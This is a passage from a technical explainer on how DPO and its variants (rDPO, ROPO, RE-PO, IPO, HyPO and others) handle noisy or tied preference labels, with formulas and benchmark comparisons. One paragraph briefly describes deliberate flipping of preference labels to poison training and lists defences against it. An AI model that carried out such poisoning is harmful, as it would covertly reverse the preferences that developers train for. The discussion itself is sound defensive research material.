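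Chance splits also have a larger effect under rDPO. When a share q of the labels favours A, rDPO's best margin is log((q − e)/(1 − q − e)), and there is no finite best margin once q reaches 1 − e. Suppose ten annotators split 6 to 4 over two equally good responses, with β at 0.1 and e at 0.2. The best cDPO policy changes the odds between the responses by a factor of 11, the best DPO policy by 58 and the best rDPO policy by 1,024. With an 8 to 2 split, rDPO puts no limit on the change. Removing the bias from the loss therefore doesn't bound the drift, and it makes the policy more sensitive to any one label.

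### Where the corrections help

rDPO's clearest success was in a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs that differed clearly in sentiment, and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. The rDPO model's average reward was 0.99 at all five checkpoints, almost the same as DPO's with clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO ended at 0.88 and cDPO at 0.83.

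Luo and colleagues gave both rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, the win rate was 40.0 per cent for rDPO, 34.5 for DPO and 29.9 for cDPO. Losses that let the margins grow further had higher win rates, which suggests that learning too little reduced win rates more in this experiment than drifting too far.

rDPO does worse on data that nobody has deliberately corrupted. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Llama 2, on three datasets. With the original labels, rDPO did worse than DPO in all six cases, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, it did worse on every dataset with Mistral and better on every dataset with Llama 2. With 40 per cent flipped, it did better in all six cases, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used unflipped data. Its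 Llama 3 model won 35.4 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with rDPO, against 42.9 per cent with DPO.

Overestimating the flip rate could produce this pattern. If 86 per cent of the labels on a pair favour one response and the assumed flip rate, e, is 0.2, rDPO treats the pair as if 110 per cent of clean labels favoured that response, so the margin has no limit. The correction also assumes that errors are random, but natural errors may not be.

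Chowdhury and colleagues prove how much random flips cost in data. For a log-linear policy, and with data that cover the relevant features well, rDPO's shortfall in reward is of the order

(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of pairs, and the formula leaves out factors for β and coverage. Reaching the same guarantee as with clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

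The bound allows unlimited drift on a single pair because its proof assumes that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed range. Nothing in the rDPO loss keeps them there, so a developer has to limit the policy's movement in some other way. For neural networks, the bound on the parameter error also contains a term that more data doesn't remove.

### Using the margin to judge the label

Neither correction identifies which labels are wrong. Most newer methods try to identify them from the policy's own margin. If the policy strongly favours the recorded loser, then either the policy or the label is wrong. DPO in effect treats the policy as wrong and gives such pairs the most weight.

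ROPO alternates between training and filtering. In training, it adds a term to the DPO loss that reduces a pair's weight when its margin is very negative. It then discards the pairs with the highest loss, usually 20 per cent of the data. For the prompt of each discarded pair, it samples new responses from the policy and pairs them with the two original responses, always labelling the original as the winner. It adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset and starts the next round.

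ROPO's loss and DPO's loss both fall steadily as the margin rises, so for any given policy they would discard the same pairs. The term ROPO adds can therefore improve the filter only by changing the policy. In an experiment on the TL;DR summaries, Liang and colleagues found that mislabelled pairs made up 60 per cent of the highest-loss fifth of pairs under ROPO and about 34 per cent under DPO.

They call filtering the most effective part of the method, but their results suggest that the loss matters more when labels are noisy. With Mistral on UltraFeedback and 40 per cent of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate was 82.7 per cent. Changing the loss raised it to 86.3 per cent, then adding filtering raised it to 88.1, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7.

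ROPO's added term tolerates flips because its optimum depends only on which response gets more labels, not on how many more. This makes it a poor choice for ties. If the labels for two equally good responses split 6 to 4 by chance, ROPO's optimal margin at its main setting is 2.04, compared with DPO's 0.41. At a β of 0.1, ROPO's margin changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of more than 700 million.

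RE-PO uses expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model that contains hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is whether each label is correct. Each annotator has a reliability r, the share of their labels that are correct. The first step computes the probability that a label is correct:

confidence = r × sigmoid(m) / [r × sigmoid(m) + (1 − r) × sigmoid(−m)]

RE-PO's second step trains the policy on both the label and its reverse, weighting the label by the confidence and the reverse by one minus the confidence. It also moves each annotator's reliability towards the average confidence in their labels. With a margin of −2, the confidence is 0.55 for an annotator whose reliability is 0.9 and 0.17 for one whose reliability is 0.6. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, RE-PO raised Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.3 to 44.4 per cent. If a dataset doesn't identify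 its annotators, RE-PO uses one reliability for all labels.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate depend on the pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts e by logistic regression from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up, it alternates between improving this prediction and training the policy with

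FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − e) × sigmoid(m) + e × sigmoid(−m)]

When e equals 1 − r, a step on this loss is the same as a RE-PO step with freshly computed confidences. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how they estimate the flip rate. The table shows the weight each loss gives a pair when e is 0.2, with ROPO at its main setting. A negative weight pushes the model away from the recorded label.

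| Method | m = −5 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| ROPO | 0.27 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| RE-PO and FA-DPO | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

RE-PO and FA-DPO almost ignore a label that the policy strongly contradicts. The label's weight stays positive as long as the reliability is above 0.5, so the step still weakly favours the recorded winner, although Cao and colleagues describe low confidence as reversing the direction of training. When e is 0.2, the best margin for a 6 to 4 split is log 2 under both methods, as it is under rDPO.

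These corrections can also make a shared bias worse. In the earlier example, a taste for length gave the longer of two equally good responses 60 per cent of the labels. FA-DPO's features don't depend on which response won, so it estimates the same flip rate for a pair whichever response won. If that rate is 20 per cent, the correction turns the observed 60 per cent into an estimated true preference of 67 per cent, which increases the length bias.

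### Routing and down-weighting suspicious pairs

PLC-DPO considers three possibilities for each pair: the label is right, the label is flipped, or the pair is a tie. By default, the first 7 per cent of training is plain DPO. After that, the algorithm standardises each margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high value counts as evidence for the label, a low value as evidence of a flip, and a value near zero as evidence of a tie. The algorithm converts this evidence into three weights that add up to one, which it applies respectively to the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a penalty on large margins before adding them together. When no possibility dominates, the update stays close to plain DPO.

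Once most margins are positive, subtracting the mean can make a pair with a below-average margin look flipped, even when the policy ranks the two responses in the same order as the label.

Luo and colleagues avoid this in their own method, RW-DPO, by not subtracting the mean. They give each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the plain DPO update, 0.5 gives no update, and a weight below 0.5 reverses the label.

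1. Train the policy with DPO and give every pair a weight of 1.
2. Compute all the margins and divide them by a measure of their spread that outliers barely affect.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if the policy agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. Otherwise lower it, and lower it further for a stronger contradiction.
4. Continue training with the new weights, then return to step 2.

In the first pass, the setting for language models gives a weight of 0.91 to a margin one unit of spread below zero and 0.66 to a margin two units below. It keeps every weight above 0.5, so it reduces the influence of suspected flips without reversing them.

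The next table shows win rates against DPO with clean labels, and how much of each method's total correction went to labels that were flipped.

| Result | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, win rate | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| PLC-DPO, win rate | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO, win rate | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| PLC-DPO, share of correction on flipped labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
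| RW-DPO, share of correction on flipped labels | 26% | 43% | 51% |

Both methods beat DPO trained on clean labels at every flip rate, but identifying flipped labels can't explain most of that advantage. RW-DPO flagged only 30 to 31 per cent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, about three quarters of its flags were wrong. PLC-DPO did equally well even though it applied its correction to flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers flipped no labels, with win rates of 53.8 per cent for PLC-DPO and 52.8 per cent for RW-DPO.

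The choice of judge may account for some of the gain. The reward model that judged these responses also disagreed with 23 per cent of UltraFeedback's labels, and *PLC-DPO* reports that those pairs tend to get a higher flip weight. Correcting those labels would move the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, whether or not the labels were wrong. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO still beat DPO, with win rates of 57 per cent on 200 prompts and 61 per cent on 80.

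Better algorithms can improve detection only up to a point, because a single label contains little information. Luo and colleagues consider an ideal detector that is given the true margin d and a prior probability of 50 per cent that a label is flipped. It still errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27 per cent at a margin of 1 and 12 per cent at 2. Classifying every label correctly in a dataset of n pairs requires true margins of about log n, or roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs.

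Fewer than half of labels are also flipped in the first place, so a label that contradicts the majority preference is less likely to be a flip than it may appear. Suppose 10 per cent of labels are flipped and 88 per cent of clean labels would favour A. A recorded preference for B is then a flip only 45 per cent of the time, and more often reflects an annotator's real minority opinion.

### Training for the worst plausible label

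*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes a method, DPO-PRO, that doesn't try to identify wrong labels. It starts from the recorded share q of verdicts in favour of A, assumes that the true share lies within some range around q, and trains against the value in that range that gives the highest loss:

worst share = q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

The sign is minus when the policy favours A and plus when it favours B. The parameter ρ sets the width of the range, and the method limits the range to values between 0 and 1.

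This deals directly with chance splits. With ρ at 0.1, a 6 to 4 split gives a range from 0.45 to 0.75. Because the range includes 0.5, the worst case favours whichever response the policy ranks lower, and the best margin is exactly zero. The same holds for any q between about 0.35 and 0.65. After a 7 to 3 split, the best margin is 0.22 instead of 0.85, so at a β of 0.1 the odds change by a factor of 9 instead of 4,800.

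DPO-PRO's protection disappears when q is 0 or 1, because the range then has no width and the loss is plain DPO. This happens with every pair that has a single yes-or-no label. To avoid it, DPO-PRO needs several labels per pair or a judge that reports a probability, or else the developer has to smooth the labels first, as in cDPO.

Results were mixed for Phi-3-mini trained on UltraFeedback. Without added noise, the best version of DPO-PRO beat plain DPO by 32.6 to 29.8 per cent when judged by a reward model, but did slightly worse than DPO when judged by GPT-4o mini. With 30 per cent noise, DPO had higher win rates than every version of DPO-PRO with both judges. With 60 per cent noise, every version of DPO-PRO did better than DPO. Most of the training signal is wrong at that level, so a method that learns less from it has an advantage.

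### Comparing methods on the same noisy data

*PLC-DPO* compares several of these methods on two datasets, using clean labels and then flipping 20 and 30 per cent of the labels. The table shows average win rates on three benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It omits the results marked rDPO because the paper's list of baselines cites a different method under that name, one that corrects for length.

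| Training labels | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, clean | 50.0% | 25.9% | 46.0% |
| Nectar, 20% flipped | 56.5% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| Nectar, 30% flipped | 72.3% | 69.3% | 55.1% |
| ORPO-mix, clean | 50.9% | 50.3% | 49.2% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flipped | 60.5% | 62.0% | 49.4% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flipped | 69.5% | 68.7% | 49.8% |

The opponent in each row is DPO trained on the same labels, which gets weaker as the noise increases, so PLC-DPO's rise from 50.0 to 72.3 on Nectar doesn't mean that its responses improved. Another test in the paper used a fixed opponent, DPO trained on clean labels, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 80 prompts. As the share of flipped labels rose from 5 to 30 per cent, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 66.9 to 61.9 per cent, ROPO's rose from 55.6 to 56.9 and RE-PO's fell from 46.9 to 38.8. With so few prompts, each figure has a standard error of more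 than 5 points.

Still, robust methods can reduce performance when the labels are clean. ROPO won only 25.9 per cent of comparisons on clean Nectar, possibly because it discards a fixed share of the pairs even when few labels are wrong. PLC-DPO's performance changed little on clean labels in these two datasets.

RE-PO's results here are much weaker than in its own paper, where it raised the win rates of DPO models by 3 to 4 points. Its settings may partly explain this. When Cao and colleagues changed the starting reliability from 0.9 to 0.99, the length-adjusted win rate of their Mistral model fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent, not far above plain DPO's 28.5.

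### When the model judges its own labels

The methods that rely on margins are circular because the policy learned its margins from the same labels they are used to check. Luo and colleagues point out that the likelihood alone can't determine which labels are right, because it stays the same if every label is reversed and every reliability weight w is replaced with 1 − w. Their algorithm relies on the first round of DPO to settle this, so that round must be mostly right. RE-PO's main theorem, that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability, assumes a policy that already predicts clean preferences perfectly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust wrong labels.

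Random flips are the easiest case, since the correct labels outnumber them everywhere. With 20 per cent random flips, PLC-DPO gave a flipped label a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Lengthening the plain DPO stage from 7 to 30 per cent of training barely changed this. But when only labels on hard pairs were flipped, the figure was 29 per cent with 5 per cent of labels flipped and 59 per cent with 30 per cent flipped. At the lower rate, PLC-DPO usually rated flipped labels as more trustworthy than unflipped ones.

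Mislabelled comparisons are even harder to find and correct when the errors share a bias. Suppose that in 100 similar pairs the shorter response is better, but 70 of the labels favour the longer one. The policy learns to prefer longer responses, and the 30 correct labels then have negative margins. A method that weakens or reverses labels with negative margins will remove the only evidence against the bias.

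Sending suspicious pairs to a more careful judge avoids this problem, because the policy is then used only to choose which labels to check. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels in 20,000 pairs are wrong. At RW-DPO's detection rates, the algorithm would flag about 3,100 pairs, of which 1,200 would be mislabelled. Correcting those would lower the share of wrong labels to 14 per cent, whereas checking the same number of pairs at random would lower it to 17 per cent. The judge should also check a random sample of the unflagged pairs, since flagging can't catch errors that the policy has already learned.

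Someone who flips labels deliberately can choose which ones to flip. On a narrow topic, a few hundred wrong labels could outnumber the correct ones, and the policy would then learn the reversed preference. Methods designed for random flips offer little protection against this. Developers can limit how many labels they accept from any one contributor and compare each contributor's labels with trusted labels for the same pairs. They can also test the trained model separately on the topics where a reversed preference would do the most damage.

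## Keeping the model close to a fixed reference

Wrong labels and forced ties do less damage if the training objective limits how far any one comparison can move the policy. DPO relies on β alone for this, which limits the movement only partially.

### What β controls

When annotators split over a pair, β sets how far the policy moves, because the optimal change in log-odds is the optimal margin divided by β. The gradient on a pair is also proportional to β, so under plain gradient descent a larger β makes the first steps bigger, though they start to shrink sooner.

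No value of β limits the odds on a pair with a single label, or restrains the total probability of its two responses.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the missing limit to the way DPO turns preferences into rewards. They write a general objective in which a function Ψ converts p, the chance that one response beats another, into a score:

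average of Ψ(p) − τ × KL(policy, reference)

The average is over responses from the policy, each compared with responses from the distribution that supplied the training pairs. The coefficient τ plays the role of β. If Ψ(p) is log(p / (1 − p)) and Bradley-Terry holds, Ψ(p) is the difference between the two responses' rewards, and the objective has the same best policy as DPO. This Ψ(p) goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so if one response always wins, the best policy gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ.

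One-sided results are common in small samples. If 80 per cent of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it 51 per cent of the time. The older method, which trains a separate reward model, is less affected by this. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the preferences and its rewards stay finite, and the KL penalty can still outweigh them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

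### The squared loss of IPO

The remedy is a Ψ that stays finite. Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, uses Ψ(p) = p, so the score of a response is its average win rate g(y) against the responses in the data. The best policy is

π(y) = ref(y) × exp(g(y)/τ) / Z

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the log-odds between any two responses can't change by more than 1/τ.

To train on recorded labels without estimating win rates, let h be the log-ratio gap of a pair, log[π(w)/ref(w)] − log[π(l)/ref(l)], which is the margin before multiplying by β. Under the best policy, the gap between two responses equals the difference in their win rates divided by τ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a regression on individual labels has the same solution, with a target of 1/τ when the first response wins and 0 when it loses. Each recorded pair enters in both orders, which gives (h − 1/τ)² + h². Apart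 from a constant, this is twice

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

If a response wins a share q of the labels, the average loss is lowest at

best gap = (2q − 1) / (2τ)

The table shows how much the best policy multiplies the odds between two responses when β and τ are both 0.1.

| Labels | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 7 to 3 | 4,800 | 7.4 |
| 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion | 55 |
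| A single label | no limit | 148 |

The comparison makes IPO look better than it is, because the same number constrains the model much more tightly in IPO's loss. A factor of 148 is a gap of 5, or 0.025 per token in a 200-token response, which may be too little to learn a real preference. To let a single label move the gap by 20, a developer would have to lower τ to 0.025, and a 6 to 4 split would then multiply the odds by 55, almost as much as under DPO. IPO's real advantage is that it limits the gap even when every label favors the same response.

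IPO's squared loss also responds more strongly than DPO's loss to labels that contradict what the model has learned. DPO's weight on a pair can at most double from its starting value, while IPO's gradient grows in proportion to the gap's distance from its target. At a τ of 0.1, a flipped label on a pair with a gap of −20 produces a gradient five times as large as at the start of training.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each pair, in which A beat both others and B beat C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on A at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as τ increased.

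IPO's ceiling has not consistently raised language models' scores. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 20.4 per cent for IPO and 25.1 per cent for DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.9 per cent for IPO and 9.4 per cent for DPO with Llama-3-8B, although the two losses were level on Arena-Hard. Neither comparison added label noise, the condition under which a ceiling should help most.

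### What IPO leaves open

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO limits only the ratios between the probabilities of responses, so, like DPO, it leaves the probabilities themselves underdetermined. The proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can produce.

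Sampling new responses from the current policy fixes this in principle. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) that when both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of the IPO loss equals that of an objective with an explicit KL penalty. If the policy assigns more probability to a response that nobody had compared, it also samples that response more often, and the loss then limits that probability.

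*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of responses can also change which one IPO ranks first. Suppose A beats B 55 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 95 per cent of the time. If the data sample all three equally often, the average win rates are 0.55 for A and 0.63 for B, so at a τ of 0.1 the policy multiplies the odds of B over A by 2.3, even though most people prefer A to B. If C makes up only a tenth of the sampled responses and A and B share the rest equally, A comes out slightly ahead. The paper proves that this reversal can't happen when preferences get stronger the further apart two responses are in the ranking, as they do under Bradley-Terry.

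In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) objects to IPO using the same target for every pair. IPO trains on every label with a target margin of 0.5, which is where DPO would settle if 62 per cent of annotators agreed. That is about six times the right margin for a near-tie in which 52 per cent would choose the winner, and about a ninth of the right margin for a pair on which 99 per cent agree. IPO's overshoot on near-ties still does less harm than DPO's, which has no limit. IPO's overshoot also disappears if the network gives similar pairs a common gap, because their labels then average out.

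### Letting the limit depend on the pair

Several methods adjust β instead. In β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, each batch gets its own value:

batch β = β × [1 + k × (average gap in the batch − threshold)]

The constant k lies between 0 and 1. Batches with wide gaps get a larger β, which keeps the model closer to the reference, and batches with narrow gaps get a smaller one. β-DPO also samples the pairs in each batch, favouring those with gaps near the threshold. Rho criticises the method for applying the same β to easy and hard pairs in a batch, for discarding useful pairs, and for allowing β to become negative. With β at 0.1 and k at 0.6, a batch whose average gap is 2 below the threshold gets a β of −0.02, which reverses every label in it.

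A more basic concern is that a small β is wrong for ties. A narrow gap may mean that the label was random, and a smaller β then lets that label move the odds further. Wu and colleagues favor a small β here because they take a narrow gap as a sign of a subtle preference, which the policy needs a strong push to learn.

Rho's own method, margin-adaptive DPO, works on individual pairs. It trains a reward model on the comparisons and uses the estimated reward difference d between winner and loser to weight the DPO loss:

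weight = sigmoid(c × d) / sigmoid(d)

The coefficient c is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the weights change the best margin from d to c × d. For a close pair with d = 0.2 and c = 2, the best margin becomes 0.4. With β = 0.1, this changes the odds by a factor of about 55, compared with about 7 without the weights.

The method limits the margin on easy pairs much less than this formula suggests. To avoid enormous weights, Rho sets the weight to 1 whenever the reward model strongly contradicts the label, but those are the labels whose extra weight would have kept the margin small. With d at 4 and c at 0.3, the formula gives a best margin of 1.2, but the cut-off raises it to 3.75, close to DPO's 4. The margin still has no limit for a pair with only one label, because a positive weight on a single loss doesn't move its minimum.

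Rho tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model on the TL;DR summaries. The method beat β-DPO by about 5 per cent in net win rate at ordinary sampling temperatures and by 11.3 per cent at a high one. Most of the improvement came from learning more from close pairs, while the restraint on easy pairs mattered mainly when the model always chose its most likely token. The result supports learning more from close comparisons but provides little evidence about preventing drift.

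Capping the margin directly does address drift. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the factual errors that models made with at least 95 per cent confidence. Over about 22,000 questions, the instruction-tuned versions of five models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as the base versions. Supervised fine-tuning contributed by narrowing the models' range of answers, and preference training then widened the gap between the favoured answer and the rest. Their version of DPO caps the margin at a level that depends on the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its predictions are. The cap has no effect on well-supported preferences but stops the margin from growing on unsupported ones.

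With Mistral-7B trained for several epochs, the ceiling removed up to 35.3 per cent of the confident errors that standard DPO produced, 850 in all, without lowering scores on general reasoning tests. Unlimited margins have more time to grow over repeated epochs, so the ceiling may help less in a single pass over the data.

### Anchoring the winners

Another remedy for likelihood displacement is to add a term that rewards the winner's likelihood:

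loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(w) / (number of tokens in w)

The added term penalizes the model when the probabilities of winner and loser fall together. Its strength relative to DPO can vary widely for the same coefficient λ. Suppose that λ is 0.5, β is 0.1 and the winner has 200 tokens. At the start of training, DPO's push on the winner's log-probability is 0.05 and the added term's is 0.0025. The two become equal only when the margin reaches about 3.7, so the added term has little effect before then. Yuan used the same λ with a β of 0.5 and a DPO loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens, which made the added term's push already twice as strong as DPO's at the first step.

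The term stopped refusal rates from falling in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. In Yuan's study, the winners' probabilities held steady, but correct answers on the three test tasks became less likely. Their log-probability per token fell by 0.15 on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on the sorting task, where a token's probability fell, on average, to less than a quarter of its earlier value. In measurements made during training, the losers became about a million times less likely per token. The margin between winners and losers was less than half as large on the unquantised model, which stores its weights at higher precision.

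Losses that rely more heavily on the winner's likelihood have often done worse than DPO. Yang and colleagues measured a length-adjusted win rate of 17.3 per cent for ORPO, which combines supervised training on the winner with a preference term, against 25.1 for DPO. Pang and colleagues also found that ORPO did worse than DPO with both models they tested. With Mistral-7B, it scored 2.8 per cent on Arena-Hard, against 10.0 for DPO. Because ORPO also removes the reference model, these results can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the likelihood term. Pang and colleagues' own method scored much lower when half the pairs got supervised training instead of DPO, which also suggests that the term works best in small amounts.

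Unreliable labels make the term riskier. Its effect doesn't fade as the margin grows, so throughout training it keeps raising the probability of the nominal winner of a tie, or of the worse response in a flipped pair. The term also doesn't keep the policy close to the reference, and if the winners came from other models, it pulls the policy towards those models.

Jiang and colleagues propose computing the likelihood term on the reference model's training data instead of on the preferred responses. If the reference has learned those data well, maximising their likelihood amounts to minimising the KL divergence from reference to policy. This term doesn't depend on preference labels, and it covers prompts that don't appear in the comparisons. Like any measure computed on the reference's samples, it is better at keeping the policy from losing the reference's behaviours than at keeping it from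 developing new ones.

### When the reference prefers the worse response

Everything so far assumes that the reference is worth staying close to. When the reference favours the loser of a pair, DPO tends to reduce the weight on that pair too early. Let a be the log-odds of winner over loser under the policy, and b the log-odds under the reference. The DPO margin is β × (a − b). With β at 1, b at −3 and a at −1, the margin is 2 and the weight on the pair has fallen to 0.12, although the policy still favours the loser. IPO can stop correcting such a pair entirely. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), if b is below −1/(2τ), which is −5 at a τ of 0.1, the IPO loss can be zero while the loser is still more likely.

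Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a β of 0.1, Yang and colleagues measured how often even the best policy under the standard KL-regularised objective would not favour the preferred response. That policy's log-odds for the preferred response over the rejected one are the reference model's log-odds, b, plus the reward difference divided by β. The sum was not positive for 45.5 per cent of pairs. The reward term averaged 0.20, while b had a standard deviation of 47. An average of 0.20 implies a reward difference of 0.02, or a win rate of 50.5 per cent under Bradley-Terry, so the reward scores were probably on another scale. The 45.5 per cent is best read as roughly the share of pairs in which the reference favoured the rejected response.

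The paper overstates the difference between DPO and the standard objective when it concludes that they have different goals on these pairs. When labels follow Bradley-Terry, DPO's average loss is lowest at the same log-odds as the standard objective, whether positive or negative. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that the two share a best policy whenever the reward fit has a finite solution. On these pairs, the best policy under the standard objective at that β leaves the loser more likely. The practical complaint still stands, since a developer may not want that outcome.

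Hybrid DPO, or HyPO, from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, changes one term. It replaces b with zero whenever b is negative:

HyPO margin = β × (a − max(0, b))

In the example above, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73, and it stays above 0.5 until the policy favours the winner. With no other change, the policy gave the winner the higher probability on 60.4 per cent of held-out pairs, up from 55.9 per cent, and HyPO's responses beat DPO's 55.9 per cent of the time.

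HyPO's headline gains over DPO are larger. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.7 per cent against DPO's 24.3 for Llama-3-8B, and 49.5 against 40.9 for the Instruct version. The HyPO runs behind these results also used a reference model that had already been through preference training, and required winners to lead by an extra fixed amount. Removing both additions reduced the average advantage over DPO from 8.9 points to 4.7, so clipping accounts for a little over half of it.

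Constrained preference optimisation, the method of Yang and colleagues, adds a reward for favouring recorded winners to the standard objective. The resulting loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (a − b) − s), where s = γ × [1/ref(w) + 1/ref(l)]

The shift s raises the margin that a winning response has to reach, as the threshold does in the Rao-Kupper loss. The probabilities of whole responses are so small that they would make s far too large to use, so a developer has to substitute something like the average probability per token. If that average is 0.5 for both responses and γ is 0.25, s is 1.

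Constrained preference optimisation scored 26.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1 for DPO, and 32.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, against 28.9. Its lead over DPO was much larger when the reference was poor. Yang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the rejected responses in 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the pairs, used the result as both starting point and reference, and ran each method on the remaining pairs. Constrained preference optimisation then scored between 24.3 and 27.6 per cent, and DPO between 15.5 and 17.2.

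The same paper tested a version of DPO that clips b at zero, as HyPO does. That version scored 23.9 per cent, while constrained preference optimisation scored 34.0 per cent with the same judge. The paper gives no score for plain DPO in that test, so the result doesn't contradict HyPO's advantage over DPO. But it suggests that the advantage depends on the set-up.

### Why these remedies need reliable labels

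When the reference model disagrees with a label, the reference is sometimes right. Suppose that it favours the better response in 60 per cent of pairs and that annotators flip 20 per cent of labels, independently of the reference. It then disagrees with 44 per cent of the labels, and 27 per cent of those are flipped. HyPO gives more weight to every pair where the reference and the label disagree, including those with flipped labels. If the reference favours the better response by 20 in log-odds and the label is flipped, the pair's weight at the start of training, with a β of 0.1, is 0.88 under HyPO and 0.50 under DPO. The researchers who proposed HyPO acknowledge that it may amplify severe label noise.

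Tied pairs can drift too. Suppose that two responses are equally good, the labels split evenly, and the reference favours one response by 20 in log-probability. DPO keeps that gap. HyPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 10, so it changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000 even though the labels show no preference. The original gap may be harmless, since longer responses usually have a lower total probability regardless of quality. Constrained preference optimisation leaves an evenly split tie at the reference, but it magnifies accidental splits more than DPO does. With s at 1 and β at 0.1, a 6 to 4 split multiplies the odds by about 1,500, compared with 58 under DPO.

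### Choosing β and the loss

The effect of a given β depends on the loss it is used in. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* searched over 0.01 and 0.1 for losses that sum log-probabilities over a response, and over 2 and 10 for losses that average them over its tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens each, averaged values of 2 and 10 correspond to summed values of 0.01 and 0.05. Yuan's 0.5 corresponds to 0.0025, which ties the model very loosely to the reference. These settings come from experiments with models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and are better used as a search range than as defaults.

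A developer can choose a starting value by deciding how much a chance split in the labels should be able to move the policy. If a chance 6 to 4 split should change the odds between two responses by no more than a factor of 10, DPO needs a β of at least 0.18 and IPO a τ of at least 0.043. At that τ, a single label can change the odds by a factor of 100,000. It is worth also training at a third of the starting value and at three times it, then comparing checkpoints at similar KL on judged quality and on the spread of margins on held-out ties. If two settings are within a standard error of each other in quality, the one with the smaller spread in log-odds on ties is safer.

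The choice of loss depends on what is wrong with the data or the reference:

- With mostly clear pairs and one pass over the data, plain DPO with early stopping is a reasonable default. None of the alternatives has beaten it consistently.
- With few comparisons or several epochs, a ceiling on the margin is worth testing, either through IPO or through a bounded form of DPO.
- If winners become less likely and the policy's samples get worse, a small likelihood term may help. It should leave out ties and suspect labels, and the developer should test tasks that the preference data don't cover.
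- If the reference is poor, HyPO or constrained preference optimisation may help, provided that the labels are better than the reference.

The developer can check that last condition before training by drawing a few hundred pairs in which the reference model favours the recorded loser and having a careful judge compare the responses in random order, with the labels hidden. If the judge agrees with the labels only slightly more than half the time, those pairs are mostly ties or errors, and a loss that gives them more weight will add to the drift.

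## Being cautious about responses the data barely cover

A single β applies the same constraint to a response that annotators compared a thousand times and one they compared only once. Pessimistic methods constrain the policy more where there is less evidence, by assuming that a response's quality is near the low end of what the data make plausible.

### Lucky wins and unlucky losses

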